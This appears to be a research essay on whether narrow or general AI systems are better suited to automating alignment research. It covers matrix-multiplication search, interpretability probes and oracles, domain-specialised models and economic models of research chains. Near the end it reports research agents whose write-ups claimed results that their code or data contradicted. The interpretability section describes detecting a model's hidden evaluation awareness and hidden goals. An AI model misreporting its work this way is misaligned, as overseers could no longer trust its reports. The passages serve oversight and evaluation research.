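$$T_n = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u^{(r)} \otimes v^{(r)} \otimes w^{(r)}$$

The grid records which products of entries go into which entry of the answer. In each term, the lists of numbers $u$ and $v$ specify two weighted sums to multiply together, and $w$ specifies where the product goes. The number of terms, $R$, equals the number of multiplications, so a sum with fewer terms gives a faster algorithm.

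In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned this into a single-player game. The board starts as $T_n$, and each move subtracts one term. The player loses a point for each move and tries to reach a grid of zeros in as few moves as possible. Any list of moves that gets there is guaranteed to be a correct algorithm. Their agent, AlphaTensor, adapted AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, in which a neural network suggests promising moves and a tree search looks ahead. This game usually has more than a trillion possible moves per turn, compared with hundreds in chess and Go.

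The team therefore built a lot of mathematics into the system. It designed a network that ignores the order of rows and columns in the grid, because that order does not affect the number of terms. It made training data by adding up randomly chosen terms, which gives a puzzle with a known solution. It also had the system rewrite the tensor in a random but equivalent form at the start of every game, to vary the play. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1. In ordinary arithmetic, it cut the number of multiplications used to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76.

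In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues present FunSearch, a 2023 system that uses a language model to propose solutions. They used Codey, a publicly available version of PaLM 2 that Google had fine-tuned on code, and did not train it further on their problems. People write a program that scores candidate solutions, and a skeleton of a solving program with one function left to improve. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of that function, favouring high scorers, and prompts the model for a better one. It then runs the new version, scores it and stores it if it works.

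Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried FunSearch on the cap set problem. The task is to find the largest set of points with no three on a line, in a grid with three positions in each dimension. In eight dimensions FunSearch found a set of 512 points, up from the previous best of 496. Codey, the language model, had a limited role. The team believes that it used little context about the problem, and describes it as a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas. They drew about a million samples from a fast model instead of fewer from a better one, and the choice of model made little difference as long as it had been trained on enough code. People also helped partway through by noticing that one of the discovered functions treated the coordinates symmetrically. They then searched only for symmetrical solutions, which improved a related bound further.

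The language models do much more in AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The system uses two general-purpose models, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The models edit whole files of up to hundreds of lines, and their prompts include earlier attempts, their scores and any background literature the user supplies. The system needs only thousands of samples.

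For matrix multiplication, the AlphaEvolve team supplied a description of the problem and a standard numerical optimizer, with no game, special network or synthetic puzzles. Over 15 changes, the models rewrote the optimizer, adding random noise and a penalty that pushes entries towards whole and half numbers. The resulting programs found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve beat the best known result for 14 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and matched it for 38.

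| System | What proposed solutions | Specialised parts that people built | What the proposer worked on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor, 2022 | A network trained only on this problem | Game, network design, synthetic puzzles, changes of basis | The terms of the sum |
| FunSearch, 2023 | Codey, a language model fine-tuned on code | Scoring program, program skeleton | One function of up to 20 lines |
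| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Scoring program, simple starting program | Whole programs that search for the terms |

Matej Balog, who worked on all three systems, said in VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* that the team was surprised that AlphaEvolve, "despite being a more general technology, obtained even better results than AlphaTensor". The general models replaced the network and the synthetic data, which also removed most of the work of setting up a new problem. The team applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%.

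FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, while AlphaEvolve did better with stronger ones. In the matrix task, AlphaEvolve did worse when the team restricted it to a single small model. A broad model seems to help much more when the job leaves room to decide what to try than when the job is to fill in a twenty-line function.

The result is still not a clear win for general-purpose systems, because AlphaTensor's 47 and AlphaEvolve's 48 are records in different kinds of arithmetic. Specialised search has also kept up without any language model. Kauers and Moosbauer built a flip graph, a network of correct multiplication algorithms linked by small rewrites, which a program walks through looking for shorter ones. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (2026) reports that this method beat AlphaTensor's record for 5×5 matrices, and that Moosbauer and Poole improved on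 it again by searching only symmetrical algorithms. AlphaEvolve matched the best known count of 93 for 5×5 matrices but did not beat it.

AlphaEvolve also depends on expert preparation. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use it for mathematics, found that specialists spent many months working out which goals and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared several such systems with two simple alternatives and found that, for mathematical bounds, the choice of search space mattered far more than the search method. Li and Talwalkar had found something similar for neural architectures seven years earlier. General models now propose the solutions, but people still do much of the work of setting up a problem that a machine can score.

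### AlphaFold

DeepMind's AlphaFold is the standard example of a purpose-built success. Its second version won the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes, by a wide margin, and two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Predicting protein structures suited a narrow system unusually well. The input is a sequence of amino acids, and the output is always a set of atomic positions. Biologists had been depositing measured structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and by 2020 it held around 170,000. The field had also had an agreed test, CASP, since 1994. Every two years, its organizers asked for predictions of structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, so nobody could have trained on the answers.

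Other people had spent decades creating these conditions before DeepMind built AlphaFold. A laboratory that wanted a similar system for some part of alignment research would usually have to create the archive and the test itself. AlphaTensor shows an easier way to get the data, but that method works only where a program can generate problems together with their solutions.

### Tools for reading a model's internals

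Alignment researchers have narrow tools that work, mostly for examining a model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, such as true and false statements. All it can do is predict the label from the activations.

A probe can outperform the much larger model it reads. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues trained a linear probe on a language model's activations to predict whether the model's answers were correct. The probe succeeded, while the language model's stated confidence carried almost no information about correctness. The probe had the advantage of using the activations, which do not appear in the text.

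A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild another model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features match recognisable ideas, such as a programming language or flattery. Training doesn't label the features, so researchers usually have a general-purpose model read the passages that activate each one and write a description, much as GPT-4 did for GPT-2's neurons. In 2025, however, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that simpler probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and it cut back its work on the autoencoders.

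An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes making one by adding a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the model under study, then training those weights on about a million examples in which the original model's activations replaced part of the prompt. This took 10 GPU-hours for a model with eight billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion. The oracle could then examine fine-tuned versions of the original model without more training.

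Much of the training material for an oracle takes almost no work to make. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), 37.5% of one oracle's training examples asked it to predict the surrounding text of a web page from the model's activations, so the page supplied the right answer. Another 37.5% were about the model's picture of its user, and the rest asked the oracle to predict the model's responses or the next step in its reasoning. The team then asked the oracle oversight questions it had not trained on.

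In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers used an oracle to find out whether a model believed it was in a test or in real use, even when the model did not say so. They asked the question in both orders, "evaluation or deployment" and the reverse, because the order of the options can bias the answer. They studied a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a trait for research, because knowing the trait makes an oracle's answer easier to check.

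Answers to open-ended questions are much harder to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports a separate test of published oracles on safety tasks, in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to verify. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how an oracle can fail to report particular concepts after further fine-tuning. An oracle can therefore miss information that the activations contain, so if it doesn't mention a concept, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

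Oracles are trained for one narrow job, but they need the broad language ability they get from a general model to understand the questions. A probe doesn't need that ability because it answers only one question, which its designers choose before training.

### When narrow systems win

The successes share several features. The answer has a fixed form, and a fast, reliable test can detect small improvements as well as complete solutions. Training examples are plentiful, or a program can make them. People can also specify the space of possible answers in advance, as they did for AlphaTensor's terms and the flip graph. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give a similar list for FunSearch. They excluded theorem proving because a proof checker typically returns only a pass or a fail, which gives the search little information about which failed attempts are closer to a proof.

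Some alignment tasks meet these conditions and others do not.

| Alignment task | Automatic score | Plentiful examples | Answers that people can specify in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting one defined property from activations | Yes | Yes, if researchers can label them | Yes |
| Proving a formal statement | Pass or fail | Partly | Yes |
| Finding prompts that trigger a known failure | Usually, with a model as judge | Yes | Mostly |
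| Improving weak-to-strong training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answering open questions about activations | Partly | Yes | No |
| Deciding which result matters, or what to study next | No | No | No |

Weak-to-strong training is the most instructive case because it has an excellent metric, yet Wen and colleagues still preferred Claude's own planning to evolutionary search. A good metric makes a problem suitable for automation, but a narrow system also needs a search space that someone can specify. That space is hard to specify for training methods, because a training method can be almost any program.

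General and narrow systems often work together. AlphaEvolve, which uses general models to design narrow programs, wrote a short formula that ranks machines for each incoming job in Google's data centres. The formula recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. Novikov and colleagues chose the formula over a deep reinforcement learning system because it performed better and engineers could read and debug it. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the core programs for training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

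In alignment research, general models use narrow tools more often than they write them. In 2025, Anthropic described a Claude-based investigator agent that looks for hidden goals in other models and can query a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder would work just as well without Claude, but people would then have to choose which features to look up and interpret the results.

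## Do language models trained for one field beat general ones?

A narrow AI researcher could be a language model trained mainly on machine learning papers and code, rather than a system like AlphaFold. The teams behind the research agents published no comparison with such a model, so the evidence comes from other fields, mainly medicine, finance, law, the natural sciences and competitive programming.

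In most of these comparisons, the best general-purpose model beats the field-specialised ones. But it is usually larger, newer and more expensive to develop, so the results can't show that breadth was the reason. When researchers hold size and computing power fixed, extra training on one field usually improves a broadly trained model in that field. Models trained on one field alone have mostly done worse.

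### The specialists of 2022 and 2023

Before 2023, training on one field alone looked promising. The survey *An Overview on Language Models* (2023) cites work in which models pretrained from scratch on biomedical text were a solid starting point for biomedical language tasks, although many researchers had assumed that such models needed general text first. The survey predicted that specialised models would attract more attention because they need less data and computation.

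Meta tried the idea on a larger scale with Galactica, which it released in November 2022. Galactica had 120 billion weights and was trained from scratch on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works. It scored 20.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while PaLM, a general model from Google with 540 billion weights, scored 8.8%. Four months later, OpenAI released GPT-4, a general model that scored about 42%. The comparison can't show how much of GPT-4's higher score came from its breadth, because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size and had included MATH's practice problems in the training data.

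In finance, a general model also overtook BloombergGPT. Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, which has 50 billion weights, from scratch in 2023 on roughly equal amounts of financial documents and general text. According to *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), it clearly outperformed existing models on financial tasks and was competitive on some general ones. However, the models it was compared with were open models from the year before. On ConvFinQA, a test that asks chains of numerical questions about company reports, BloombergGPT answered about 43% correctly and GPT-4 about 76%.

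In medicine, the strongest specialized model of 2023 was Med-PaLM 2, which Google made by tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), by Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, tested whether better prompting could make up for GPT-4's lack of medical tuning. Their method, Medprompt, doesn't depend on medical expertise. It gives GPT-4 worked examples of questions similar to the one being asked, with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote itself. It then asks the question several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and takes the most common answer.

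With the prompting method Medprompt, GPT-4 got the best results yet on all nine sets of medical questions in the MultiMedQA collection. On MedQA, which has questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, it made 27% fewer errors than the best specialised model and passed 90% accuracy for the first time. It also needed about a tenth as many model calls as Med-PaLM 2. Prompting a strong general model can therefore work better than tuning a different one. The study could not show whether a medically tuned GPT-4 with the same prompts would have done better still.

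### o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI's work on programming contests allows a closer comparison, because the specialised and general systems came from the same line of models. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives school students ten hours to solve six problems, each split into separately scored subtasks. In 2024 the maximum score was 600, and contestants could submit up to 50 programs per problem.

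OpenAI started from o1, a general model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the company's report, describes two changes that turned o1 into the contest system o1-ioi. The team continued the reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with an emphasis on the language C++ and the olympiad's submission format. It also designed a procedure for choosing what to submit:

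1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also wrote random test inputs, along with programs to check that the inputs were valid.
3. The system grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of these inputs.
4. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function, with penalties for failing the contest's public examples. The team tuned the penalties on problems from earlier years.
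5. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask.

o1-ioi competed live under the same rules as the students, scoring 213 points and finishing in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. If the rules had allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the system would have scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. Its programs were often good enough for a gold medal, but its selection procedure failed to identify them.

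OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, the next general model in the series, and it scored 395.64 with 50 submissions. The team sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation, without splitting the problems into subtasks or grouping the programs. During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. When a solution was hard to verify, it often also wrote a slower, simpler program and compared the two programs' outputs.

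The two systems differed in more than specialisation. OpenAI had given o3 more reinforcement learning, and the version it used for the olympiad had newer training data. The contest took place after that version's training cut-off, and OpenAI found none of the problems when it searched the training data. But OpenAI tested o3 only after the event. It also did not build a contest version of o3, so nobody knows how much the earlier system's specialised methods would have added.

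Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, help separate the effects. OpenAI simulated recent contests and estimated the rating each system would have earned.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that failed public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
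| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialising o1 raised its score by 541 points, though the extra training accounted for only 134 of them. OpenAI's next general model scored another 510 points higher, so specialisation helped a great deal at the time but produced only about half the gain over o1 that the next general model did.

The report attributes o3's gains to large-scale reinforcement learning rather than to broader data, so it is better evidence against hand-written procedures than against narrow training. Wen and colleagues reached a similar view of prescribed workflows when they built Anthropic's research agents. Reinforcement learning at the same scale on programming alone might have produced a contest system as good as o3, but OpenAI did not run that experiment.

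### Science benchmarks in 2026

For *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), Han, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba and several universities collected 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence, such as spectra, gel images and microscope pictures, from chemistry, biology and materials science. They tested 28 models that accept images. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised models 25.0%. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%. One specialised model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, scored 29.0%, ahead of several general models.

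The 12-point gap is limited evidence about the effect of specialisation. All four specialised models belong to one family, Intern-S, because few science models can process images, while the general group included flagship models running at their maximum reasoning settings. The most common cause of error, accounting for a third of the median model's mistakes, was misreading a figure, for instance by taking the wrong value from a curve. Extra training on chemistry papers would not obviously help with that. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not separate specialisation from differences in scale, training or settings.

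Astronomy has text-only specialist models of several sizes, so they can be compared with general models of similar size. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026), Lama, Das and colleagues used 204 written problems from the American astronomy olympiad. GPT-5, a general model, compared each answer with a reference solution and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0.

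| Model | Type | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General | 0.708 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 0.681 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | General | 0.654 |
| AstroSage 70B | Astronomy | 0.333 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | General | 0.328 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | General | 0.260 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | General | 0.120 |
| AstroSage 8B | Astronomy | 0.101 |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B | Astronomy | 0.083 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 0.017 |

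The strongest general models scored about twice as high as the best astronomy model. But Lama and colleagues also compared each specialised model with the nearest general model of similar size. AstroSage 70B scored 0.07 higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, AstroSage 8B scored 0.08 higher than Llama 3.1 8B, and AstroLLaMA 3 8B scored 0.04 lower than Llama 3 8B Instruct.

Whether AstroSage 8B beats a general model depends on which one it is compared with. Llama 3.1 8B scored close to zero, but judging by its name, it had not been tuned to follow instructions. Against Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had been, AstroSage 8B would have been 0.02 behind. Only the 70B model shows a convincing gain from astronomy training.

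Size alone does not explain the general models' lead. GPT-OSS 20B has fewer than a third as many weights as AstroSage 70B and scored about the same. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the answers, GPT-OSS 20B rose to 0.488 and AstroSage 70B only to 0.363. How developers train a base model seems to matter at least as much as its size, and the astronomy models were not adapted from the strongest recent base models.

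Results also depend on the type of test. Developers had reported that an AstroSage model with eight billion weights matched GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model of 2024, on multiple-choice astronomy questions. Those questions depend more on knowing facts, while olympiad problems require calculation and several steps of reasoning. The olympiad problems are public, so general models may also have been trained on them.

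*Intern-S1-Pro* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports that a broader model outscored a specialised one after training on the specialised model's data. The specialised model, Biology-Instruction, is a language model for tasks on DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion weights and was trained on general material and more than 100 specialised scientific tasks. Its training data included the data behind Biology-Instruction, which the laboratory reworded into more fluent text. Over 21 tasks, Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 and Biology-Instruction 39.24.

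Two tasks account for nearly half of the difference. Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 against 2.57 at predicting how brightly a protein glows, and 72.70 against 19.79 at classifying what enzymes do. Without these two tasks, its average lead falls from 13 points to about 8. Intern-S1-Pro lost on four tasks, including sorting non-coding RNA into families, where it scored 34.50 against 63.09. The laboratory attributes the overall gain to the model's larger size and stronger general reasoning, but the laboratory changed both at once, and the rewording may also have helped.

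Intern-S1-Pro is another example of how loosely people use the word "specialised". Han and colleagues count it among their four science models, while its makers call it a "Specializable Generalist" and present its win over Biology-Instruction as evidence for generality. It did well against general models on tasks it was specifically trained for, scoring 52.5 on the Biology-Instruction tasks, compared with 12.0 for Gemini 3 Pro and 10.2 for GPT-5.2. On questions about microscope images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher, at 69.0 to 63.3. These are the developer's own tests, but the pattern is plausible, because a general model does badly on a data format it has never seen, and training on that format makes a large difference.

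### Comparisons at equal size and compute

A fair test of broad training would compare two models with the same architecture, number of weights and amount of computation, changing only the training text. A few teams have come close to this, but with models far smaller than commercial ones.

Researchers at Apple asked how long a developer should train a model on everything before specialising it. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026), Seto, Ablin and colleagues sorted a large collection of web pages into 16 groups by topic. They trained one model on all the groups, copied it 16 times, and continued to train each copy on one group alone. If the shared stage uses $D$ tokens (fragments of text), each of the $K$ copies uses $D'$, and the total is $D_T$, then

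$$D_T = D + K \times D'$$

The team held $D_T$ fixed, which let them compare a single general model ($D' = 0$), specialists trained from scratch ($D = 0$) and the cases in between.

Among models with 1.3 billion weights and training budgets of 120 to 360 billion tokens, specialists trained from scratch did much worse than one general model. Specialists that first shared about 40 billion tokens of general training did about as well as the general model. A larger test used a formula fitted to earlier training runs to choose the best time to split the shared model into specialists. These specialists did 1.5 to 2% better than a general model of the same size across eight question-answering benchmarks. They also predicted text from specialised collections better, especially court opinions and scientific papers.

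A token of general text helps all $K$ copies a little, while a token of specialised text helps only one. Splitting starts to pay when the specialised token is $K$ times as useful to its own field:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D'} = K \frac{\partial L}{\partial D}$$

Here $L$ is the average prediction error over all the fields. Larger models benefited from more general training before reaching this point. But very small specialists, with 125 million weights, did best with no general training, probably because they had already learned about as much as they could hold.

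The 16 specialists cover the same subjects as the general model only when combined, with a program called a router sending each question to the specialist whose topic is closest. When the team allowed only two specialists per benchmark, average accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Seto and colleagues note that a developer who cares about only one field should keep training on it for as long as there is data. That advice concerns the later stage of training, because even the winning specialists shared nearly half of their total training budget.

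Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, studied that later stage more directly. They continued training Qwen2.5, a general model, on Portuguese web pages at four sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion weights. One version of each size was trained on 58 billion tokens of unfiltered pages, going through them once. Other versions went through 8.4 billion tokens of legal, medical or accounting pages seven times, which took the same amount of computation. The team then measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers on Brazilian professional exams from 2023 and 2024.

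The specialised version did better in its own field at every size. Specialisation became more efficient as models grew, although the researchers had expected its advantage to shrink because a larger model has room for both kinds of knowledge. The legal model with 1.5 billion weights reached its best result with 1.6 times less computation than its general counterpart, and the one with 14 billion weights with 4.3 times less. But the models trained on the unfiltered pages did better on general Portuguese exams. The results come from a single web collection, and the scores measure probabilities, not the share of questions the models got right.

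Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026) found in *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* that tuning can also make a model worse in the field it is supposed to learn. They trained two general models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, each with eight billion weights, on 393,000 medical and 393,000 legal examples. Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, cut Llama's average from 66.2 to 50.7 on medical tests, from 60.3 to 53.9 on legal tests, and from 67.8 to 51.6 on general tests. Part of the damage may come from interference between the two fields. Qwen lost only 1.6 points in medicine and gained 2.7 in law.

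The study's own method raised both models' average medical scores by about 2 points and their average legal scores by 6 to 9. It adds a separate block of weights for each field and trains a router to choose which block to use for a given text. The original network stays intact, so the best specialist in the study still contains the whole general model.

| Study | What the team held equal | Result in the specialised field |
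|---|---|---|
| Seto and colleagues, from scratch | Size and total computation | Much worse than general training, except in very small models |
| Seto and colleagues, after general training | Size and total computation | 1.5 to 2% better across general benchmarks |
| Malaquias Junior and colleagues | Starting model, size and further computation | Better in all three fields, at all four sizes |
| Cao and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning | Starting model | Worse in three of four averages |
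| Cao and colleagues, added blocks | Starting model | 2 points better in medicine, 6 to 9 in law |

In these studies, broad pretraining followed by carefully designed training on one field beats either stage alone. Nobody has published a similar test at the scale of Claude or GPT, or on research tasks, so applying the result to alignment research requires large extrapolations in both scale and type of task.

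### Where tuning wins

Tuned models do best on jobs that repeat one format many times. CaseHOLD asks a model to pick the correct summary of a court's ruling from several options. Cao and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's score on it from 52.3 to 76.1 but cut its score on a general law exam from 68.0 to 46.0. The tuned model would suit a company that needs to sort millions of rulings, but a lawyer with varied questions would be better off with the original.

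Programming is a much broader skill, but tuning a general model for it has also helped. Meta made Code Llama in 2023 by continuing to train its general model Llama 2 on code. Malaquias Junior and colleagues cite results in which the version with seven billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens of code, matched a Llama 2 ten times its size. Continued training on code also beat training the same architecture on code from scratch, and Code Llama outperformed AlphaCode, a specialist model that Google DeepMind trained from scratch.

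Commercial developers have released coding variants of much stronger general models, with smaller gains. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2-Codex solved 56.4% of the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 55.6% for GPT-5.2, the general model it was based on. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the scores were 64.0% and 62.2%. Strong general models have usually already been trained on a lot of code, so specializing them in coding adds less.

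OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, presenting it as a model that combined the coding skills of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. It scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a much larger gain than GPT-5.2-Codex had made over GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.3-Codex was a new model as well as a coding-tuned one, so it is unclear from this score how much the tuning contributed. A month later OpenAI released GPT-5.4, a general model that included GPT-5.3-Codex's coding abilities.

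OpenAI thus merged its coding variants into its general line within months, much as o3 outperformed o1-ioi. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated their experiment in OpenAI's Codex scaffold that summer, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, a general release. A specialised variant can still be useful until a general model matches it, or to a buyer who needs a small model for one job.

The successful variants all had broad abilities. OpenAI did not remove GPT-5.2's knowledge of chemistry or persuasion to make GPT-5.2-Codex, and the legal version of Qwen2.5 retained most of what Qwen had learned in English. Models trained from scratch on a single field came closest to narrow training, and general models overtook the largest of these, Galactica, within four months.

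## What technical reasons favour broad training?

Comparisons between general and field-specialised models show which did better, but rarely why. Four factors could give broad training an advantage. A research project is a sequence of very different tasks. Alignment researchers have written too little text to train a model on. Skills learned in one subject may improve performance in others. The hardest parts of research cannot be scored automatically. A narrow system could get around some of these obstacles, usually by relying on people or by starting from a general model.

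### A chain of unlike tasks

To run an alignment experiment, a researcher has to find earlier work, choose a question, design a test, write the code, run it, notice results that come from bugs, and interpret the rest. A serious mistake at any step can make the whole project worthless.

Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step doesn't change the odds at any other. The probability of finishing the project is the product of the probabilities of success at each step.

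| Who does the work | Success on four steps | Success on the other six | Projects finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| General system alone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 11% |
| Narrow system alone | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| People alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 35% |
| General system, with people on six steps | 0.8 | 0.9 | 22% |
| Narrow system, with people on six steps | 0.99 | 0.9 | 51% |

The narrow system is nearly perfect on four of the ten steps, but it has only a 50% chance of success on each of the other six, so when it works alone it gets through all six less than 2% of the time. To match the general system, it would need a success rate of about 0.69 on each of those six steps. If people do them instead, it finishes about half of its projects, which is more than people finish alone and more than twice as many as the general system finishes with the same help. But people still do six of the ten steps, so the amount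 of research still depends on the number of researchers.

Economists have studied this kind of production for decades. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. He modelled a product that takes $n$ tasks to make. Leaving out capital, expected output is

$$E(y) = nB\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

where $B$ is output per worker when everybody performs perfectly, and $q_i$ is the expected share of the product's value that survives the $i$th task. Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs don't add up to a good one. Because the $q$ values multiply, a good worker is worth most alongside other good workers. By the same reasoning, a system that excels at four research steps is most valuable to a team that excels at the other six. If the system has to work alone, its developers should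 improve the weakest steps first. Raising one step from 0.5 to 0.6 increases output by 20%, while raising another from 0.99 to 1 adds only 1%.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a related model for the automation of research itself. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), total output depends on the amount $Y_i$ produced at each task:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

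The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. A paper on automation and growth sets it below one, which makes every task essential. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and two tasks at one unit each, output is 0.5. Raising one task to 100 units brings output to 0.99, and no further increase in that task can bring it to 1. AlphaFold is one of the paper's examples of AI that automates part of research. In the paper's simulations, growth accelerates slowly until machines take over the last of the scarce tasks. The paper is a preliminary draft and its measurements of past automation come partly from querying ChatGPT, so the pattern of slow acceleration is more useful than the dates.

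Tests of research agents show the same compounding. *EXP-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents could carry out experiments from AI papers. On tasks where graders checked execution, agents averaged 20.6% on an initial monitoring check. The average fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, to 0.4% when the implementation did too, and to 0.2% when the code also had to pass an execution check. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports that its agent completed 26.5% of sub-tasks on average and beat the baseline on the main sub-task in only 1 of 15 full runs. According to the review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents built on models from 2024 and 2025 outperformed human experts at AI research tasks when time was short but did worse than them when it was long.

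The clearest numbers come from *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of 11 benchmarks for scientific agents. Its hardest end-to-end tasks give the agent a hypothesis about language models, the conditions to compare and the measurements to make. A language model then checks the agent's report, code and data files against a list of required items. The best agent in the original study satisfied 68.2% of the items on average but completed only 3% of the tasks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* that their own system, running on a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro, satisfied 416 of 507 items (82.1%) and completed 4 of 40 tasks. If each item were satisfied independently at that rate, a task with the average of about 12.7 items would be completed about 8% of the time, close to the observed 10%.

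These results show that errors compound, but they don't compare narrow systems with general ones. The models named behind the agents on AstaBench's end-to-end tasks were all general-purpose, and the agents still failed. The items they missed don't obviously need broad ability. Qiushi's most common failure, on 16 of the 40 tasks, was to leave out repeated runs or statistical tests, and a narrow system trained to be thorough might do better on that. Some other failures came from missing resources, as when a task called for GPT-3.5 or LLaMA-2 and the agent could not access it.

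The independence assumption is also too simple. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the agent failed to obtain a dataset, so it also failed the items for significance testing and cross-validation. Clustered failures leave more projects free of them than the same number spread evenly.

A bigger weakness of the chain argument is that researchers can often try again. If someone can recognise a failed step, and a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, the success rate of a step rises from $q$ to $1-(1-q)^2$. In the ten-step example, one retry per step raises the general system's success rate from 11% to 66% and the narrow one's from 1.5% to 18%. With two retries, the rates are 92% and 45%. Kremer himself describes production in stages, where a worker inspects the item before adding to it, as when Rembrandt's assistants painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands.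 Qiushi's records contain 184 repair steps across its 40 runs.

But retrying helps only if somebody notices the failure. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) cites AstaBench's finding that in 16% of judgements on individual criteria, the agent's paper appeared to satisfy the criterion but its code or data contradicted this. An AstaBench control called Faker, which runs no experiments, scored 25.4% on the hard tasks at about three cents per task, compared with 21.0% for an agent running on OpenAI's o3. A reader who saw only the reports would miss many of the steps that needed repeating.

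Two other economic models differ on how well people can fill the gaps. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Gans and Goldfarb argue that people who hand some tasks to a machine can concentrate on the rest, which become more valuable. If so, people paired with a narrow system might do better than 0.9 on the six steps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) consider the cost of passing work back and forth. They model production as a sequence in which AI can do several neighbouring steps as one chain, and find that a firm may do best to give AI a step that people do better if it lies between two steps that AI is doing. In the ten-step example, four scattered strong steps could require eight handovers between the narrow system and people, while four consecutive ones would need only two. The cost of handovers is a reason to prefer one system for the whole project, even if it is mediocre at parts of it.

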